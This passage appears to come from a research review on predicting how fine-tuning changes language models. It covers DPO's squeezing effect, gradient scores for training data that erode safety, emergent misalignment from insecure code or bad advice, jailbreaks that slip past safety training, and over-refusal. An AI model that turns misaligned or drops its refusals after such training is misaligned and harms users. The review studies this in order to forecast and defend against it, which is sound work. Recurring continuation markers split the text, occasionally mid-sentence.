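These experiments support the decomposition more as an explanation than as a forecast. They compare the shapes of curves with an account of opposing pressures, which can fit many curves if nobody computes the strength of each pressure beforehand. The prompts also came from the training set or the same source, so the experiments provide little evidence about prompts very different from the fine-tuning data.

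### The squeezing effect

Direct preference optimisation trains a model to make preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely, but several research groups had noticed that long training runs make even the preferred answers less likely. Ren and Sutherland attributed this drop to what they call the squeezing effect.

Consider a model in which only the final layer learns. Pushing down an answer with a step of size s changes the logits by s(p − y), where y now marks the rejected answer. The rejected answer's logit falls by s times one minus its probability. Every other logit rises in proportion to the probability that its answer already has. Take four possible answers and a step of size 1:

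| Answer | Probability at the start | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80.0% | 89.6% | 74.9% |
| B | 12.0% | 6.8% | 15.5% |
| C | 6.0% | 3.2% | 7.3% |
| D | 2.0% | 0.4% | 2.3% |

Pushing down D changes the four logits by 0.80, 0.12, 0.06 and −0.98. Exponentiating these changes multiplies A's share by 2.23, B's by 1.13, C's by 1.06 and D's by 0.38. The shares then add to 1.99, and dividing by this total leaves B and C with about half the probability they had. D lost only 1.6 percentage points, but A gained 9.6, mostly from B and C, which the training did not target.

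Pushing down A, the likely answer, spreads its probability over all the other answers. The push on A is also weaker, at 0.2 instead of 0.98. In ordinary supervised training, the push towards the target weakens as the model learns it, but a push against an answer gets stronger as that answer becomes less likely. The direct preference optimisation loss offsets this only by weakening both pushes once the model separates the preferred and rejected answers well.

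The linear approximation predicts the squeezing effect. For the push on D, the decomposition predicts log-probability changes of 0.16, −0.52, −0.58 and −1.62, which have the same signs as the true changes of 0.11, −0.57, −0.63 and −1.67. A forecaster would miss the effect only by leaving out the softmax term and assuming that the other answers share whatever probability D loses.

On other prompts the effect looks different, because the logits that rise most are still those of the answers likely on the training prompt. Suppose the kernel transfers half of the push to a second prompt, where B has a probability of 80%, A 10%, C 8% and D 2%. A, the most likely answer on the training prompt, then rises from 10% to 13.6%, while B falls from 80% to 77.7%.

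For a model like the one in the table, Ren and Sutherland prove that the rejected answer always becomes less likely and that the most likely of the remaining answers always becomes more likely. How the other answers change depends on the distribution. If all the answers start equally likely, the lost probability spreads evenly. The proof ignores the upward push on the preferred answer, which can cancel the effect if both pushes act on the same input, as they do until the two answers diverge.

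The same pattern appeared in experiments on real models. During eight passes of direct preference optimisation, nearly all the tracked answers became less likely, while the total log-probability of the model's top choice at each position rose from −113 to −63. This rise was faster than that of the trained answers during supervised fine-tuning, from −130 to −90. Longer supervised training beforehand makes the model's distribution more peaked and, as the theory predicts, it made the other answers lose probability faster.

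The best evidence that the damage comes from pushing down unlikely answers is an experiment by Ren and Sutherland. If that explanation is right, making the rejected answers more likely before preference training should help, although it seems odd to train a model on answers that people disliked. They tried this with a model of 1.8 billion weights. Before preference training, the model did slightly worse than an ordinary one, with ChatGPT preferring its answers 47% of the time. After the model had four passes of preference training, ChatGPT preferred its answers 69% of the time and Claude 60%.

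This effect matters for safety because preference training is a common way to teach refusals. If the rejected answers are harmful texts that the model would almost never write, lowering their probability mainly raises the probability of whatever the model already tends to say, which may not be a refusal.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training answers, so the formula must average over those answers, weighting each by its reward. Tomihari (2026) derived this version in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* and split the kernel into Tomihari and Sato's two parts, P and F. P depends on how similar the model's features are on two inputs, and F comes from the weights below the final layer.

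Tomihari proves that if the features on any two inputs have a non-negative inner product, P raises the sampled token more than any other token on every other prompt. The model mostly samples answers it already favours, so rewarding them makes it more confident. The condition on the features is plausible, because the cosine similarity between different samples' features averaged 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B, with a minimum of 0.25, and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, with a minimum of 0.04.

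Tomihari then trained Pythia-2.8B with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and measured the entropy of the first token. This entropy is lower when the model concentrates its probability on fewer tokens. It fell throughout training, and the model's answers became less varied. After one pass on data split by reward, the entropy was 1.52 for the high-reward group and 2.44 for the low-reward group.

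This causes overconfidence differently from the squeezing effect, by pushing likely answers up. It also shows that P is limited as a forecasting tool, because P can make an update stronger on one prompt than on another but always favours the same token. Any more selective spillover has to come from F, which is much harder to compute.

### Forecasting which answers a model will forget

Forgetting is a natural test of these forecasts because a model either still gives the right answer or does not. In *What Will My Model Forget?*, Jin and Ren (2024) fine-tuned three models, with 400 million to 3 billion weights, to correct one mistake at a time. They then looked for new mistakes among 3,600 examples from 36 tasks the models had learned earlier.

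In one case, after FLAN-T5, a Google model, was fine-tuned to correct its answer to a question about research methods, it wrongly decided that two questions about losing weight were not duplicates. On the research-methods question, the logits of "not" and "duplicates" fell by 3.38 and 3.78, which did not affect the answer because neither token had been a plausible one. About a tenth of this change carried over to the weight-loss prompt, where these tokens were the two leading candidates. Their logits fell by 0.26 and 0.40, so "duplicates" went from 0.07 ahead to 0.07 behind.

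The kernel gives a formula for how much carries over. If Δz(u) is the logit change on the corrected example, the change on another example is

Δz(o) = K(o, u) K(u, u)⁻¹ Δz(u)

These kernels required far too much computation, so Jin and Ren replaced them with a small learned kernel, the inner product of two vectors produced by a second language model. They trained this second model on records of what earlier corrections had caused the first model to forget.

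Jin and Ren compared their methods with a baseline that ignores the new correction and flags any example that earlier corrections often made the model forget. This works to some extent because some examples are easily forgotten whatever the model learns next. The learned kernel predicted forgetting fairly well for BART0 but failed for FLAN-T5. A classifier that predicted forgetting directly from the inner products, without predicting logits, was more accurate across their experiments. They built the baseline into this classifier by starting from each example's past odds of being forgotten, so the inner product only had to account for the particular pairing of correction and example. Retraining on the examples the classifier flagged also prevented more forgetting than retraining on random ones.

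The failure on FLAN-T5 is evidence against the simplified kernel, but not necessarily against the tangent kernel itself. The successful forecasts don't support the third premise, because they relied on records of past forgetting instead of gradients at the starting weights.

### Scoring training examples for safety risk

A developer may want to turn the forecast around, fixing the prompts of concern and asking which training examples would do the most damage. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, tried this on Llama-2-7B-Chat. A gradient step on a training example z lowers the loss on another example z′ by roughly

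η ∇ℓ(z) · ∇ℓ(z′)

where ℓ is the loss. If z′ pairs a harmful request with a harmful answer, a large value means that training on z makes the harmful answer more likely.

They took ten such pairs about illegal activities, averaged their gradients and searched for similar gradients in Alpaca and in Dolly, another set of ordinary instructions and answers. They used only the first ten tokens of each answer, since these usually show whether the model is refusing. They also scaled every gradient to length 1, because short answers otherwise tended to score higher. They then fine-tuned the model on the 100 examples with the highest or lowest scores and tested it on 520 harmful requests.

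The simple score failed. On Dolly, the supposedly most dangerous examples led to harmful answers 4.9% of the time and the supposedly safest ones 47.9% of the time. The researchers then subtracted each example's similarity to the gradients of safe answers to the same ten requests:

| Share of harmful answers after training on | Alpaca, highest 100 | Alpaca, lowest 100 | Dolly, highest 100 | Dolly, lowest 100 |
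|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by harmful gradients only | 46.6% | 53.1% | 4.9% | 47.9% |
| Ranking by harmful minus safe gradients | 66.5% | 3.8% | 53.3% | 17.5% |

Random sets of 100 examples gave 13.0% for Alpaca and 8.2% for Dolly. The highest-ranked harmless examples from Alpaca did about as much damage as 100 openly harmful ones, which gave 65.8%.

He and colleagues attribute the simple score's failure to unknown confounding factors, but the linear theory suggests a reason. Apart from the scaling, the two-sided score predicts the log-probability margin between the harmful answer and the refusal. The simple score predicts only the harmful answer's log-probability, which can rise while the refusal's rises even more, so a gradient forecast for safety has to compare both answers.

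Picking examples without gradients, by how closely their internal activations resembled those of the harmful pairs, gave 71.0% on Alpaca, slightly more than the gradient method, but only 31.8% on Dolly. Many of the selected examples were lists, bullet points or mathematics questions, so part of the risk may come from the format of the answers.

### Influence functions and tests by retraining

The score of He and colleagues describes the first step of training. Influence functions, an older tool from statistics, address a different question, which is how the finished model would differ if the developer had left an example out. For a model trained on n examples, removing z changes the output at x by roughly

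(1/n) J(x) H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. All the derivatives are taken at the end of training, so the formula can explain a run but cannot forecast one that has not happened.

The factor H⁻¹ accounts for what the model would still learn from the other examples if one were removed. If a dataset contains the same example twice, both copies get a high first-step score, although removing either may change almost nothing. But the formula assumes that training ended at a well-defined minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of large networks, and H is far too large to compute exactly for a language model. The formula also predicts no effect for an example that the model fits perfectly, because the gradient there is zero, even if the model learned something from that example alone. TracIn, which He and colleagues adapted, is a compromise that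 adds up first-order effects at several checkpoints during training.

The decisive way to check any of these estimates is to train on different data and compare the results. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* did this in May 2026 with groups of examples. It fine-tunes one copy of a model on unsafe answers and another on safety preferences to get a danger direction and a safety direction in weight space. An example's risk score is the cosine similarity between its one-step weight change and the danger direction, minus the similarity with the safety direction, summed over the trained weight matrices.

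To first order, an example's similarity to the danger direction reflects how much more likely its answer is under the unsafe copy than under the original model. A harmless text scores highly if learning to be unsafe also makes the model more likely to write it.

The researchers sorted examples into five groups of 1,000 by score, fine-tuned a separate model on each group with LoRA and measured how often it answered harmful questions. These are the results for Qwen3-8B trained on Dolly:

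| Scoring method | Highest-risk group | Second | Third | Fourth | Lowest-risk group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger minus safety direction | 71.3% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 7.3% | 2.6% |
| Safety reward model | 59.8% | 14.9% | 4.6% | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Gradient score of He and colleagues | 3.5% | 28.9% | 38.7% | 22.4% | 15.6% |

The new score ranked all five groups correctly in 10 of 12 cases, which covered three models, two datasets and two versions of the danger direction. The gradient score of He and colleagues ranked them correctly in 1 of 6. A method that separates the highest and lowest groups on one model can evidently fail to do so on another, or fail to order the groups in between.

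The new score has a smaller advantage over the reward model, which only rates how safe each text looks. The average gap between the highest-risk and lowest-risk groups was 49.9 percentage points for the new score and 43.8 for the reward model. The new score also needs two extra fine-tuning runs, although a developer might reuse the scores for other models. Scores computed on Qwen3-8B also ranked the groups correctly for models with 14 and 32 billion weights and for a Llama model, which suggests that the score largely captures properties of the data rather than one model's gradients.

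The experiment is an imperfect test of the third premise. The researchers computed the gradients at weights where safety was especially sensitive to movement, near the ordinary starting weights but not at them. At less sensitive weights, the harmful-answer rate for the highest-risk group fell from 71.3% to 38.4%. The size of the weight change also predicted the damage poorly. In a run on Dolly, Qwen3-8B at first moved quickly along the danger direction while its safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, but the score dropped below 1.

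### Safety loss without conflicting examples

If benign fine-tuning is dangerous because of a few examples whose gradients conflict with safety, as these methods suggest, then removing those examples should keep the model safe. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two versions of it that had extra safety training, using 100 Alpaca examples chosen either at random or for having the least conflict. Before this fine-tuning, the original model gave harmful answers to 6.2% of the test requests, and the other two gave none.

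| Starting model | Random 100 | Least conflict, method of He and colleagues | Least conflict, outlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| Extra training on 256 safety examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| Extra training on about 10,000 safety examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

The low-conflict examples did less harm in five of the six comparisons, so Guo and colleagues' description of the damage as comparable is a little too strong. But no selection kept the rate below 52%. They conclude that conflicting gradients affect the severity of the collapse but are not necessary for it, and they look for the cause in the curvature of the model's last layers instead.

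The experiment is strong evidence against filtering out a few bad examples as a defence, but weaker evidence against gradient forecasts. As Guo and colleagues describe it, their version of He and colleagues' method ranks examples only by similarity to harmful gradients. This one-sided ranking had already failed in the original experiments, where the lowest-ranked Alpaca examples gave 53.1%, almost the same as here. The two-sided ranking had found examples that gave only 3.8%, though on an older model that random examples also affected less.

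The type of fine-tuning also matters. Guo and colleagues updated all the weights, and the original model's rate after training on 100 Alpaca examples was 75.4%. When they used LoRA instead, it was only 2.4%. The May 2026 experiments used LoRA, which may partly explain why their lowest-risk groups did so little damage. LoRA alone did not keep the model safe, though, because on the same Llama model the rate was 0.4% after training on the lowest-risk Alpaca group but 65.8% after training on the highest-risk group.

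A ranking also shows only that some examples conflict with safety more than others. If nearly every Alpaca example pushes the model slightly towards answering instead of refusing, even training on the 100 with the least conflict will make it refuse less, and a linear forecast could be right about all of them. To test this, one would have to forecast how far and in which direction each set of examples moves the margin between refusing and complying, then compare the forecast with the margins after training.

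## From log-probabilities to behaviour

The fourth premise of a linear forecast is that predicted changes in log-probability become changes in what the model writes. A developer could correctly forecast the margin between refusing and complying and still not know how often the fine-tuned model will comply. Experimenters usually compute log-probabilities for answers they have chosen in advance, but users see answers the model writes itself. Most safety tests then use a judge, usually another language model, to label those answers. A forecast can go wrong at any of these points even if the first three premises hold.

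### The starting probability

The log-odds of an answer are the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the probability of everything else the model might write. They suit a linear forecast because, for a choice between two tokens, they equal the difference between the logits. But how much a given change in log-odds changes the probability depends on the starting probability. A rise of 2 takes a probability from 0.25% to 1.8%, or from 27% to 73%. The second change would be obvious, but a test that samples 50 answers would miss the first about 40% of the time.

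A forecaster therefore needs the starting log-odds as well as the change, but the starting log-odds are hard to measure for rare behaviour. If a model gives no harmful answers in 400 samples, its true rate could plausibly be anything up to about 0.75%. If the log-odds are forecast to rise by 4, the final rate could then be anywhere from almost zero to about 29%.

The probability of an answer also depends on the competing answers. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem in pretraining, where developers want to predict test scores from the amount of computation. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with computation for about 90% of questions. Dividing the right answer's probability by the total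 for all the listed choices reduced that share to 40%, and scoring each question as right or wrong weakened the relationship further. Much of the predictability disappeared before answers were scored as right or wrong, because the prediction had to cover the wrong choices too. A log-probability margin includes only one competing answer, so it leaves out most of the alternatives available to a model that writes freely.

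### Fixed answers and free writing

The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so small changes add up over a long answer. If fine-tuning raises the log-probability of each of 100 tokens by 0.05, the whole answer becomes about 150 times more likely. A forecast that is wrong by 0.05 per token gets the answer's probability wrong by the same factor.

Even a very large rise in an answer's log-probability may leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Suppose the model gives the first word of a harmful answer a probability of one in 10,000, and fine-tuning adds 40 to the combined log-probability of the words after it. The answer is now about 10^17 times more likely, but the model still begins with that word only once in 10,000 tries.

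Nadaf's measurements include an extreme case of this mismatch. Before any fine-tuning, the margin between a misaligned and an aligned answer averaged −79 but ranged from −328 to +133. On some prompts the starting model gave the misaligned answer a much higher probability than the aligned one, yet it wrote no misaligned answers in any of the tests. Other models had written both answers, so the starting model would probably never have produced either one.

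### What the judge counts

Nadaf used Betley and colleagues' scoring rules, in which a judge rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. If fine-tuning lowers a model's typical alignment score from 95 to 35, its misalignment rate therefore stays the same, but a further drop to 25 could raise the rate to nearly 100%.

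In practice, the judge gave only ten different alignment scores to 2,100 answers from models fine-tuned on bad financial advice, and more than four fifths of the answers received either 20 or 30. The misalignment rate therefore mostly measured how often the judge chose 20 rather than 30. The rate also depends on how answers are counted. For one set of 700 answers, it was 58.3% when every answer counted equally and 45.4% when Nadaf averaged by question and left out answers about the training topic.

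Judges also disagree with one another. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), two models scored the same 100 texts for alignment, and their scores had a rank correlation of 0.60, so no forecast could closely match both.

A low rate of misaligned answers may also reflect the choice of test prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned on mixtures of insecure code and harmless examples. Even with 90% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of their answers to the usual questions were misaligned. When the prompts also included instructions that resembled the insecure training data, the rate rose with the share of insecure code. A linear forecast could in principle predict this rise, because the Jacobian depends on the whole prompt, but only if the forecaster included such instructions.

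### A forecast from the first training step

In July 2026, Nadaf tested whether gradients at the starting weights predict how fine-tuning changes safety-related margins. The test used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and two fine-tuning datasets: the insecure code of Betley and colleagues, and the same code presented as teaching material.

Nadaf assembled 195 pairs of answers to 75 prompts, nearly all unrelated to code. Each pair had a misaligned and an aligned answer of similar length. Three models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial or extreme-sports advice wrote both answers, so that the margin would not simply reflect a difference in style between fine-tuned models and the original. Nadaf averaged the pairs for each prompt, which gave 75 clusters.

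The forecast is the dot product of the margin's gradient at the starting weights and the sign-based direction of Adam's first training step, which is computed from 64 examples. It gives the rate at which the margin begins to change as the weights move in that direction.

For both datasets, the first step pushed the average margin towards the misaligned answer. Insecure code pushed it about 7% more strongly than the educational version did. Its push was stronger for 69% of the prompts, which would almost never happen by chance.

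Nadaf then fine-tuned the model with LoRA, three times on each dataset, and measured the margins at six points between step 20 and step 375, the end of the run. The correlation between the first-step readings and the actual movements was 0.77 to 0.80 at every point, so the readings accounted for about 60% of the variation between prompts. This is good evidence for the third premise, since the gradients of coding examples predicted which prompts about marriage, boredom and ruling the world would move more. The relationship was as strong at step 20 as at step 375, which is evidence against a change midway through training that shifts the effects to different prompts.

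However, the average margin barely changed after step 20. In the runs on insecure code, it had risen by 37.4 at that point, when the model had seen 320 of the 6,000 examples, and by 39.5 at the end. The later measurements are therefore a weak test of whether a linear forecast holds over a long run.

The correlation does not test the predicted size either, because Nadaf fitted the slope between readings and movements after training. If every weight took one full step at these runs' learning rate of 0.00001, the first-step reading would imply that the margin rises by about 178 on average. The actual rise was about 40 after 375 steps. The comparison is rough, because the runs used LoRA and began with smaller steps, but the unadjusted reading would still be a poor forecast of size.

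### Movable prompts and harmless data

The forecast distinguishes between prompts much better than between datasets. Across prompts, the forecasts for insecure and educational code had a correlation of 0.99, and the forecast for one dataset predicted the changes caused by the other nearly as well as those caused by its own.

Comparing datasets is harder. The cosine between a weight change and the margin's gradient shows how directly the change pushes towards misaligned answers, whatever its length:

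| Weight change | Average cosine with the margin's gradient |
|---|---|
| First step on insecure code | 0.0194 |
| First step on the educational version | 0.0179 |
| First step on secure code | 0.0184 |
| First step on harmless chat | 0.0235 |
| First step on insecure code with the answers shuffled | 0.0317 |
| Complete fine-tuning of three misaligned models | 0.0028 to 0.0037 |
| Random direction | 0.000003 |

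A developer ranking datasets by this score would have judged harmless chat more dangerous than insecure code. Insecure code paired with the wrong prompts scored even higher. Nadaf could not explain what the shared push consists of, though some of it may be the general drift that any fine-tuning causes. Comparing insecure with educational code is more informative because both datasets contain the same code.

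The low scores of the three misaligned models are a further problem for a linear forecast. These models give misaligned answers to unrelated questions, but the cosine between their weight changes and the direction towards misaligned answers is five to seven times smaller than for a first step on insecure code. Nadaf concludes that the first-order approximation describes the start of training but not its end. However, the three models were trained on bad advice rather than code, and a large weight change can raise the margin a great deal even when its cosine is small.

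Other measurements of the starting model also show which prompts are vulnerable. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* used the model's activations on each prompt before narrow fine-tuning to predict 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment scores afterwards. This method predicts judged behaviour without gradients. But it predicts the final score rather than the change in score, so it may partly identify prompts on which the model already did badly.

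### Margins and judged answers

After training, the margins had risen by an average of 39.5 for insecure code and 35.0 for the educational version, which is the order predicted from the first step. The judged answers showed the reverse order, so the forecast of which dataset was worse held for log-probabilities but not for behaviour.

This failure deserves less weight because the behavioural test was weak. It used 400 answers per model, but to only eight questions, three of which never produced a misaligned answer. For one of the models trained on insecure code, the 95% interval for the misalignment rate ran from 0% to 15%. The model may also have been too small to show the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and found consistent emergent misalignment in only two, both with more than 200 billion weights, whereas Nadaf's model has 14 billion. The experiment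 shows that a reliable difference in margins can have no visible effect on behaviour, but it doesn't show whether margins are a poor guide to behaviour when misalignment is strong.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports results for more strongly misaligned models. Models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time. Their average shifts in log-likelihood towards fixed misaligned answers were 0.448, 0.470 and 0.412. The financial model ranked highest on both measures, but the sports model ranked second on the first measure and the medical model second on the other. With only three models, all trained on bad advice, this is weak evidence that the measures agree.

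### Blocking activations and blocking gradients

Nadaf also looked for the internal features through which the effects of narrow training spread. Nadaf ran the starting model on the same texts twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. The main differences between the two sets of activations gave a "persona subspace" of up to four directions, out of 5,120, at each of three layers.

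Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice, removing these directions from its activations during training but not during the test. None of 2,100 answers was misaligned, compared with 27.7% after ordinary fine-tuning and 27.5% when Nadaf removed random directions instead. Removing the persona directions from the weight gradients, so that the trained matrices could not write along them, barely changed the misalignment rate, which was 26.6% with this filter and 26.7% without it.

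The first result has a large drawback, because the model also failed to learn the reckless financial advice, which it had given 90% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning. Nadaf therefore can't tell whether the operation blocked misalignment specifically or any kind of bad character. The two experiments also differed in which matrices were trained, so each can be compared only with its own control.

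The contrast is compatible with a linear account, in which everything passes through the weight change. Suppose a trained matrix writes to direction 1, and a later, fixed layer copies direction 1 to direction 2. A filter that stops the matrix from writing to direction 2 does not block this indirect route. The Jacobian includes such routes because it measures the effect of each weight on the final output. Blocking them all would require removing the gradient of the persona activations with respect to the weights, which Nadaf did not try.

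Blocking the activations changes the Jacobian during training. A linear forecast would have to compute the weight change with the block in place, then compute how that change affects outputs once the block is removed. It would use J(x)J_b(x′)ᵀ instead of the usual kernel, where x′ is a training example and J_b is the Jacobian of the blocked model. If this kernel predicted almost no change in the margins, the linear account would explain the result. A forecast with the usual kernel would not include the block, so it would predict the same misalignment as before.

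Nadaf also did the reverse, adding the main persona direction to the activations of the starting model without any fine-tuning. The strength in this table is relative to the typical length of the activation vector:

| Strength | Average alignment score | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 94.0 | 0.0% |
| 0.15 | 90.9 | 0.3% |
| 0.20 | 79.9 | 5.6% |
| 0.25 | 61.5 | 19.8% |
| 0.30 | 38.8 | 45.4% |

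A line through the first two rows would predict a misalignment rate of about 1% at a strength of 0.30. The average score starts to change earlier than the rate, but its fall also accelerates. At a strength of 0.50, fewer than 5% of the answers were coherent, so the measured misalignment rate dropped back to 5.4%. These interventions changed activations, not weights, but they show how sharply judged behaviour can change as the strength of an intervention increases steadily.

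### Bad data from four domains

Nadaf next kept the amount of bad training text at about 230,000 tokens and varied how many domains it came from, out of code, medicine, finance and sports. The tests used 52 prompts from outside these domains.

Training separately on a quarter of that amount from each domain raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 109, 118, 123 and 123. If the model were linear, adding the four weight changes together would raise it by the sum, 472. The actual rise was 116, less than three of the four produced on their own. This is a large departure from linearity, but part of it may come from measuring log-probabilities. They can't go above zero, so their rises would stop adding up even if the logits were perfectly linear.

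Training on all four domains together gave a rise of 128. Nadaf calls this more than additive because it exceeds the 116 from combining the weight changes, though it is far below 472. The excess also depends on the output. Joint training made the aligned answers more likely as well, and on the margin between the two answers it had a smaller effect than combining the weight changes:

| Weight change | Rise for misaligned answers | Rise for aligned answers | Rise in margin | Judged misaligned |
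|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training on four bad domains | 128.2 | 83.9 | 44.4 | 26.9% |
| Four separate weight changes added together | 115.6 | 62.1 | 53.5 | – |
| Joint training on four harmless domains | 115.2 | 77.2 | 38.0 | 1.0% |

A linear account would not be refuted if joint training changed an off-target output by more than the sum of the changes from separate training. Suppose training on one dataset must raise an output with Jacobian (1, 0) by 1, and training on another must raise an output with Jacobian (−0.6, 0.8) by 1. Separate training gives weight changes of (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8), which add up to (0.4, 0.8). Each of these changes lowers the other dataset's output by 0.6, so joint training needs a larger weight change, (1, 2), to meet both requirements. An off-target output with Jacobian (0, 1) then rises by 2 instead of 0.8, although the model is exactly linear.

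The judged answers present a bigger problem for forecasting. Bad and harmless data raised the margin by similar amounts, 44 and 38, but the bad data produced 27 times as many misaligned answers. Even a perfect forecast of both margins would have given little indication of this difference. The mismatch was reversed for insecure and educational code, where the margins differed but behaviour did not clearly follow. Whole-answer margins probably include many changes in style and wording that are unrelated to whether an answer is harmful.

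In the judge's ratings, spreading the data across domains had no clear benefit or harm. The rate of 26.9% for four bad domains was not reliably above the single-domain average of 15.4%, and a mixture of only code and finance had the highest rate, 41.0%.

### Early or late in training

A linear forecast is most credible near the start of training, before the slopes have had time to change, so it would help to know when misalignment appears. To find out, Schreiber and Goldstein saved models during fine-tuning and had them complete sentences about topics such as power, violence and deception. For code, they compared each model trained on insecure code with one trained on secure code, and looked for the last checkpoint at which the alignment scores did not differ significantly.

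In the seven code runs that ended in misalignment, the last safe checkpoint came between steps 8 and 36 of 40. By then, the models had learned on average 93% of the insecure coding skill. All 12 models trained on bad medical advice became misaligned. One had no safe checkpoint, and in the other 11 the last one came between steps 1 and 4, when the training loss had completed on average only 38.6% of its fall.

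The two percentages are not directly comparable, since one measures a coding skill and the other a loss, but the difference in steps is clear. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute it to subject matter. Reckless medical advice overlaps with test questions about safety and harm, so a model that learns to give such advice also learns to fail the test. Medical training harmed the models' truthfulness on a separate test much later, after 88.1% of the fall in loss on average. The early misalignment is therefore partly ordinary learning, which is easiest to predict with a linear forecast, and the spillover to less related behaviour comes later.

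Misalignment can build steadily from the start of training but become noticeable only late. Suppose the log-odds of a misaligned answer start at −8 and rise by 0.2 at every step. The probability is 0.03% at the start, 0.25% after 10 steps, 1.8% after 20, 12% after 30 and 50% after 40. A test of a few hundred answers would find almost nothing in the first quarter of the run and a serious problem at the end, although nothing about the training had changed. Schreiber and Goldstein define a checkpoint as safe if their test detects no difference, so their definition has the same weakness.

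One of their own experiments suggests that such hidden changes occur, at least in Qwen3-235B. They gave hostile instructions, such as to be evil, to versions of two models saved before misalignment appeared on the ordinary test. Under three such prompts, the early version of Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time, compared with 52% to 53% for the fully trained model and 21% to 27% for the model trained on secure code. The early version of DeepSeek-V3.1 was closer to the secure-code model.

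Other studies point to gradual change. In most runs in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, misalignment rose roughly logarithmically as the training loss fell. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found no reproducible sudden shift in the model's internal representations that would predict the onset of misalignment. In Nadaf's runs on financial advice, 30.0% of answers were already misaligned a quarter of the way through, compared with 27.7% at the end. Gradual change is compatible with a linear forecast but does not show that the forecast would be accurate, because slopes can also change gradually.

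Schreiber and Goldstein could not save intermediate versions of GPT-4o, so they lowered its learning rate to 3% of the default. The model kept 97.7% of its performance on the coding task and lost 76.5% of the misalignment. In a linearised model, gradient descent with a lower rate follows the same path more slowly, so lowering the rate cannot produce a different path with fewer side effects. The result could still fit a linear account if the coding score approaches its maximum early on the path while the log-odds of misaligned answers keep rising. The slower run would then stop after the model has learned the task but while misaligned answers are still rare.

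## Safety fine-tuning, its reach and its erosion

To predict whether a model will refuse a dangerous request, a developer has to forecast whether safety fine-tuning on a limited set of requests will produce refusals on others, and whether later training on something else will weaken them. The linear theory applies to both forecasts, with the base model's weights as the starting point for the first and the safety-trained model's weights for the second.

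### How far refusal training reaches

Let f(x) be the refusal margin for a request x, which is how much more log-probability the model gives to a refusal than to a harmful answer. If S is the set of safety training requests and training moves their margins to Y, kernel regression predicts

f(x) = f_base(x) + K(x,S) K(S,S)⁻¹ (Y − f_base(S))

Where K(x,S) is close to zero, the added term is negligible and the model behaves like the base model. Suppose the base model's margin is −3 on every harmful request, so that it complies about 95% of the time if its only options are to comply or refuse. Safety training then raises the margin by 8 on the training requests. If 90% of this change carries over to a new request, the margin becomes 4.2 and the model complies 1.5% of the time. If only 10% carries over, the margin is −2.2 and the model still complies 90% of the time. Training longer on the same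 requests would barely help with such a weakly linked request, but adding a few similar examples could.

Strong links also have a drawback, because safety training makes a model refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) draws on XSTest, a test set that includes 250 safe prompts of this kind to detect models that refuse too much.

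Nobody appears to have tested the prediction directly, by computing the kernel between safety data and new requests and comparing it with what a language model then refuses. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive a formula containing this kernel, but they call its terms intractable to measure in large models. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, came closer by computing how a gradient step on the first word of a refusal changes the internal activations of a version of OLMo 2 with about a billion weights. To first order the change is −ηJJᵀg, where J here is the Jacobian of the activations and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to them. These changes partly matched the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts in the trained model. But the calculation covers only how a step on one prompt changes the activations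 for that same prompt, so it doesn't show how far refusal spreads to others.

Less direct evidence suggests that the reach of safety fine-tuning is wide but has gaps. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, a mechanistic study from 2024, found that safety fine-tuning makes small weight changes that act mainly on unsafe inputs. Jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusals, can produce activations much like those of safe prompts, and the weight changes then have little effect on them. The kernel formula would predict this if jailbreaks are only weakly linked to the plainly worded requests in the safety data. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe et al., 2026) describes a similar result from earlier work, in which models refused less often when prompts avoided the tokens that activate refusal-related directions.

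A few safety examples can restore a model's refusals of plainly harmful requests. Guo and colleagues used only ten to bring the rate of harmful answers back to 0% in models whose refusals had collapsed after training on 100 harmless examples. Fifty were enough after training on 5,000 harmless examples. Links between harmful requests must therefore be strong in these models. However, the models had already had safety training, and Huang and colleagues found that models relearn a behaviour faster than they first learned it, so ten examples might do much less for a base model.

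### Why narrow refusals erode faster

How much fine-tuning erodes alignment depends on the aspect of alignment and the training method. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) tracked 15 aspects and found that safety, factual accuracy and controllability were often among the most vulnerable. Supervised fine-tuning caused the largest and fastest changes, while reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards caused much smaller ones.

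Huang and colleagues use a first-order approximation to explain how safety erodes. Let q be the probability that a model answers a harmful request safely. A small change in the logits changes q in proportion to q(1 − q), so a model that nearly always refuses loses safety slowly at first.

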